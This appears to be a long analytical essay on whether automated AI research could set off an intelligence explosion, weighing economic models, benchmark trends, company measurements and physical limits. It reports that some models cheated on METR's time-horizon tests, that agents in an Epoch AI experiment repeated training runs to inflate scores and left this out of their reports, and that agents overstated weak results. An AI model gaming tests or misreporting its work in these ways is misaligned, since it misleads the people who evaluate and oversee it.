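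The last column gives β from the standard research model, where a higher value means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Chips have by far the lowest value. Research productivity fell quickly there because the industry added researchers so fast and pushed the technology so far. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication of work, so λ is 1 and λ/β is about 5 for chips. If machines did all the research, and their number rose in proportion to chip density, progress would accelerate strongly. For the US economy λ/β is about 0.3, well below the threshold of 1. Moore's law therefore seems to be a poor example for the sceptics, although it is their favourite. Whether harder discoveries would stop AI from accelerating depends on β in AI research.

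Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is the right standard. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took many more researchers than the first.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a different reply, that AI could supply the extra researchers. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers that can be run at the same cost grows 18-fold in about 15 months. The chip industry took four decades to increase its number of researchers that much. The calculation is somewhat generous, because part of the growth in effective compute comes from spending more on hardware, and it applies only once AI can do the research.

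### What an intelligence explosion would require

Falling research productivity is part of Thorstad's broader case against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving machines will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence.

His first premise is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a model in which this takes less than 18 months.

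The next premise is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement. But he accepts that the decline may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This concession is significant if a short burst of progress is enough to cause trouble.

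Thorstad then argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and that physical constraints will eventually close off every route to improvement. He notes that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, if it hadn't already. So far, though, training computation has grown much faster than chip density, because developers have used more chips.

The last premise is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. Thorstad cites a survey that found exponential increases in computation but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

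This premise depends heavily on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance metric that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon now does, at least for the kinds of task it covers. But a longer time horizon doesn't obviously mean greater intelligence, so he could still ask why it should produce a proportional gain in the ability to design AI.

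Thorstad also thinks that the main philosophical arguments for an explosion are weakly supported. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, and suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

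Bostrom's argument is more detailed. In his model,

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where I is the system's intelligence, optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system supplies the effort in proportion to I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that dI/dt is proportional to I². He bases this on Moore's law, on the assumption that roughly constant effort produced regular doublings.

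Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since it rose 18-fold. He is right, but the correction is smaller than that figure suggests. Using the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the effort needed for one more unit of chip density still fell, roughly as 1/I^0.8 if density stands in for I. Bostrom's equation then makes dI/dt proportional to I^1.8, so I still reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad's stronger objection is that Bostrom's use of Moore's law requires intelligence to rise in proportion to chip density, which it does not.

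Walsh thinks that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at the human level. He also expects machines to run into fundamental limits. Some problems are undecidable, so no amount of computing power can solve them in general, and for others the work required grows faster than any exponential increase in speed.

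Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that skill at a task differs from the ability to improve how one learns it. He pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People had made all the improvements to the algorithms.

Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each objection in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He argued that a system that surpassed people in every domain would also surpass them in AI research, and that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems. He also argued that diminishing returns need not halt growth, because gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit. That sum does grow without limit, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to exceed 10, so such growth can be very slow.

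Yampolskiy nevertheless called the objection about learning probably the strongest, because it was still speculation that a system could keep improving intelligence. Since then, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, has found improvements that cut the time needed to train such models by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Walsh's distinction is still useful, but AI now contributes to work he said people did alone.

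### Bottlenecks

Even if AI becomes extremely good at some parts of research, the other parts can limit the total. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 on analysis and coding and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half s times as fast and leaves the second half unchanged, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

If AI makes analysis and coding 10 times faster, the project takes 55 days instead of 100, a speedup of 1.8. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5 days, a speedup of just under 2. Even if analysis and coding took no time, the experiments would still take 50 days, so the speedup could never exceed 2. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of the work, the maximum would be 10.

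Economists call the slow parts weak links. Jones (2026), whose research model the case for acceleration relies on, gives the example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model based on US data. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output would be only about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

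Those figures are for the whole economy, which has many more slow physical steps than AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. In its model, better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency alone eventually has little effect because human work limits growth. Growth can avoid this limit only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

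Choosing what to work on may be one of the last research tasks that AI automates. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers often expected that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews.

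The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can reorganise their work to use more of whatever has become abundant. In the example above, AI might think a thousand times as much about choosing and designing experiments, and so learn the same amount from half as many. The project would then take 25 days, a speedup of four. The speedup is limited to two only if each discovery always needs the same experiments.

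### How far thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of thinking falls by 1% relative to the price of computation, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of thinking to computation by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is greater than 1 and complements if it is less than 1. When σ is 0, extra thinking is useless without extra computation.

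Economists often represent this with the formula

F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is the pace of research, K is computation for experiments and L is thinking, and all three start at 1. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches 2^(−1/ρ), which is the upper limit on the speedup from thinking alone.

| σ | ρ | Maximum speedup |
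|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no maximum |

The first row matches the 100-day project example. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speedup at between about 2 and 100 times. But these estimates come from other industries, often from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude.

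Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models produced contradictory results from the same data. In the first, the inputs are labour and computation, and σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs almost perfect complements.

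The results conflict because the price of computation fell while the size of a frontier experiment grew. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that each one became more expensive relative to wages. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

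The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research computation, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computation. This assumption effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Forethought argues that research depends less on experiments at the largest scale. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computation for AI, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's best guess is that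 ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the limit would have little effect early in an intelligence explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware.

Growth may fail to accelerate even without a maximum speedup. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where σ is 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computation, so a 1% increase in thinking alone raises research output by only about a third of 1%. This reduces the effective value of λ/β to about a third of what it would otherwise be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. The adjustment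 lowers them to between about 0.4 and 0.6, too low for software progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describe the evidence on computation as mixed. They think its effect on growth depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest two ways to test this directly. One is to assign researchers computing budgets at random and compare how much they discover. The other is to check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would be expensive because confirming that a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run.

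## What measurements show about the pace of progress and AI's part in it

AI progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, hire more people or find better data, or because AI helps with the research. Only the help from AI creates a feedback loop. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the pace has changed and then estimate how much of any change AI caused, which is much harder.

### The time-horizon series

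METR's time horizons are the best-known record of the pace of AI progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR combined two sets of software and research tasks with 66 new, shorter ones, and timed people with relevant expertise on them. The best models it tested, such as OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Growth seemed to speed up in 2024, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible doubling time of four months for that year, which would be eightfold annual growth.

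Later models followed the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also warns that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding, which the tasks measure, and describes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. A change of test does not explain the faster trend. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

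For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the simplest form of singular growth. This doesn't rule out singular growth, but nothing in those first six years of data required it.

The measurements became less precise just as growth seemed to speed up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest on record in December 2025. Two months later, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The two estimates imply 1.3 doublings in two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to nearly four doublings.

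The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of the software tasks had an estimated length over eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. One or two extra successes can therefore move the estimate by many hours. Lee pointed out in April 2026 that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

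Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. Models sometimes find a way to pass a test without doing the task, and METR detected this more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four doublings, or over a year of progress even on the faster trend.

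Other measures also show a speed-up, but mostly in the same kind of work. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several metrics and found it on three. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models with verifiable rewards. A fourth metric showed no comparable acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before models that reason at length were introduced, so a change would have been hard to detect. Progress on programming and mathematics probably accelerated after 2024, but there is much less evidence about tasks that are harder to check.

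### An S-curve tested against later models

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data available to them and concluded that the inflection point, where absolute growth stops increasing, had already passed. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not start to flatten until far in the future.

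Results from later models are hard to reconcile with a logistic curve that had passed its inflection point by the end of 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the longest horizon measured by then was just under five hours, so the ceiling could not be much above ten hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded that within weeks, although the bottom of the interval did not. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it in June even with every detected cheat counted as a failure. Cotra also mentions very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a compiler, on which agents have done work that would take people weeks or months, though not perfectly.

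Ge, Bastani and Bastani also proposed a more complex model, in which language models' basic abilities and reasoning improve at separate rates. This resembles successive S-curves, with reasoning taking over as the gains from pre-training slow. The model implies an inflection point in the near future, and a few months of further growth can't rule that out. They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. METR itself supports their point, saying that small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. But forecasts of a slowdown, including the one by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, are equally fragile.

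### A doubling at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, probably the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on condition that Anthropic could redact the published report. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, the efficiency of algorithms, internal surveys, and records linking progress to particular staff members. METR also conducted about 15 interviews.

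The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

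METR's figure was higher than the factor of 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this was because METR included newer models that the public could not yet use. thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Public data can therefore lag behind a real acceleration by several months.

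METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that autonomous work by AI was not yet the main source of acceleration, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more.

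The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had no AI assistance, so it relied on ruling out other explanations and on what staff said. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions on the grounds that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

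The doubling itself is also open to doubt. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, the doubling could partly be a return to normal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, so scores could accelerate even if ability did not.

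METR also looked for bottlenecks, which should appear as AI takes over more of the work if the slow parts of research limit the rest. It saw no evidence of a significant limit on algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

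### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Staff at AI companies often report gains much larger than the measured change in pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

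METR had criticised similar evidence before. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. In its trial with experienced open-source programmers, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. In a progress report in February 2026, METR wrote that newer tools seemed to be helping, but that changes in how programmers worked had made the trial itself unreliable.

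Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The quality of the code may not have risen with the quantity, and some of it may be code that no one would have thought worth writing by hand.

Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was making the company's labour about 1.55 times as fast. Overall progress would speed up by less than that. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of research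 labour, better algorithms also depend on computation for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

Suppose that AI makes research labour as a whole 1.5 times as productive, that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of research labour when computation is fixed, and that algorithms account for 70% of progress. By a rough calculation, algorithms would then improve 22% faster, and overall progress would be 16% faster. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to make research labour about six times as productive to double the overall pace.

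This suggests either that METR's doubling involves a much larger productivity gain than outsiders had estimated, or that something else contributed. Perhaps the models improved a great deal during 2026. The factor of 12 that employees reported might be too low for some tasks and far too high for others, and the polls don't show which.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more direct measurements of what AI does in its research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern", its name for a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct the work. Some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The system consists of coding agents, models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves.

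On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes, as judged by an AI classifier, involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these figures did.

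The company's November report, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often the agents succeed without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

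These figures suggest that the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's everyday research work was roughly two to three hours in October. Eight months earlier, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, a weaker model than OpenAI's newest ones, was 12 hours on METR's own tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differ, but one would expect a shorter horizon on everyday research. Unlike METR's tasks, everyday research requires knowledge of earlier decisions, and often no one has specified exactly what a good result would be.

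The rise between March and October may also overstate how much the agents improved. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, OpenAI warned that staff might have changed which tasks they delegated as the models got better. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents were good at, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. If they delegated harder tasks instead, the figures would understate the improvement.

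The most important ideas still came mainly from people. The same Russian report describes interviews about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's recent flagship models. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety said that all the main ideas came from people and that agents helped carry them out. Some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were still better than the agents at choosing research directions, but one was not at all sure this would last.

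Heavy use of agents shows that researchers value them, but it doesn't measure how much agents add to progress. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. When 101 research staff were asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computation. These sacrifices are large, but no one actually had to make them.

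OpenAI's measure of results shows a smaller change than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the leading models since late 2024. This comparison differs from METR's, which compared Anthropic with its own past, and Epoch AI's figure already includes part of the period in which agents became useful. Still, the small difference is a reason not to assume that every leading company's progress has doubled.

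### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and organisational investment.

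This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without obviously affecting the company's pace of progress, but not strong evidence that AI made no difference. Steady progress requires more effort as ideas get harder to find, and AI may have supplied some of it. *My picture of the present in AI* had also included a guess that AI helped Google DeepMind less than its rivals, because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents.

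Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, later gave AI more credit. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant that AI helps build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI building them alone. Perhaps the effect had grown since October, or perhaps AI's contribution was important but still too small to speed up progress measurably. The interview isn't enough to tell which, and it is weaker evidence than the October finding, which rests on measurements.

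### Attempts at complete research projects

Two experiments tested whether agents could do a whole piece of AI research without human help. Both used human work the models had not seen, so the models could not just remember the answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method of post-training. Each agent had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the main type of AI chip, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

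GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from outside the scope of the task. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also reported misleading results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the labour such agents save.

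Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its training data probably included the human paper, and it based its method on part of the solution, so its result is hard to interpret as a test of invention. The result does suggest that putting a known idea into practice was still difficult. The experiment's main weakness is that it covers a single discovery, and human researchers might also fail if asked to match one particular paper.

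Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested less clearly defined work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The unpublished papers' human authors then reviewed the results.

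The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to those in the human papers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, found that the ideas failed, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They spent less than half of the model budget.

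The agents failed despite receiving feedback. They sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

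Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could easily affect a close decision, but the decisions were not close. The experiment is therefore convincing about the models it tested but much less informative about how long their weaknesses will last.

### How fast progress and weak research can coexist

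AI agents that would fail alone can still save people a lot of time, which may explain how Anthropic could double its pace with AI when agents of a similar generation could not produce one acceptable paper. Agents might greatly shorten the coding and experiments in a project while people still choose the question and judge the results. If the same agents had to do the whole project, they might fail every time because they would make bad choices at the start.

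The measures also emphasise different abilities. The capability indices consist mostly of tasks that a program can check, while Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement about what is worth doing and when to start again. Most work at an AI company falls somewhere between the two. Even the models that score highest on a broad index can do poorly on ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

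Ability at messy work might still be growing just as fast from a lower level. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons themselves differed widely. If the horizon for some kind of work is 50 times shorter than for software but grows at the same rate, it is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years if the doubling time is four months. The delay could be much longer for research judgement, because no one has shown that it improves at the same rate.

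Success on complete projects could also rise quite suddenly. If a project requires ten good decisions and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 11% of projects. At 90% it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. Real decisions are not independent, and a good researcher can recover from a bad one, though the agents in the experiment rarely did. But the example shows why agents may get steadily better at individual decisions for some time before they complete noticeably more projects.

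Kirgis and colleagues tested models that were publicly available by the summer of 2026, while METR's data included models that Anthropic finished training in the autumn. A few months of progress may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

### The record of forecasts

People who follow AI closely have often expected progress to be slower than it was. Cotra expected agents to still fail about half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, but abandoned this view after seeing Opus 4.6's results. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

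The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in a more systematic review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

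Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, also underestimated them. Todd predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress that rest mainly on expert intuition, but it is weaker evidence that progress will keep exceeding expectations. It covers only eighteen months, and the questions were related, so someone who underestimated the models' abilities would probably have been wrong about both benchmarks and revenue. Neither measures a model's ability to do AI research on its own. Over longer periods, people have also overestimated progress, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

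## Physical limits, from power supply to the laws of physics

Forecasts of AI ability depend heavily on judgement. The supply of electricity, chips and money for training and running models is easier to measure, and over the next few years it will largely determine how fast computation can grow. The laws of physics also limit computation, but those limits are much higher.

### Power, chips and money before 2030

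The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or around 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year. The IEA thinks shortages of energy equipment and chips have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but that investment could ease them and allow higher growth after 2030.

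*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to American data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the country's grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. Data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so 19% growth in their use equals about 1% of the whole grid, or half of what the grid adds in a year. But if both rates continued, by about 2030 data centres would need more new capacity each year than the entire grid adds.

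Even where enough electricity exists, getting it to a new site can take years. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that this delay is the main problem in the United States. In Europe, a large data centre waits 6.1 years on average for a grid connection, according to a power equipment supplier's survey reported in TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. The supplier expects the wait to be 5.6 years in 2031. Local opposition can also delay projects. Arshad reports that on 3 November 2026 American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

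The queue for grid connections greatly exaggerates what developers will build. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* puts total American requests at 1,066 gigawatts (GW), about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. Many requests are duplicate or speculative, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of the total, or roughly 300 GW. Even that is about three times the 100 GW that Gillett cites as a projection for all AI computing worldwide in 2030, if growth continues at its 2025 rate.

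Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, but gas turbines are scarce too. The IEA estimates that gas plants at data centres will supply 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using electricity more efficiently inside data centres would help only a little. About 30% of the power that enters a data centre doesn't go to AI, according to Nvidia figures in the Los Angeles Times, and much of that 30% goes to cooling. Eliminating this loss would increase useful power by 43%, which is less than one year's growth at the 2025 rate.

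Chip output is growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Leading developers can increase their computation faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. But if they started with a quarter of the total and their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years.

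Money might run short before energy does. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and will rise by another 75% in 2026. At that rate, it would exceed the world economy's current annual output in about ten years. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that investors cannot sustain the present growth in pre-training computation beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. The condition seems easier to meet than it once did, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected. But spending is growing quickly too, and Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

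### Delays and ceilings

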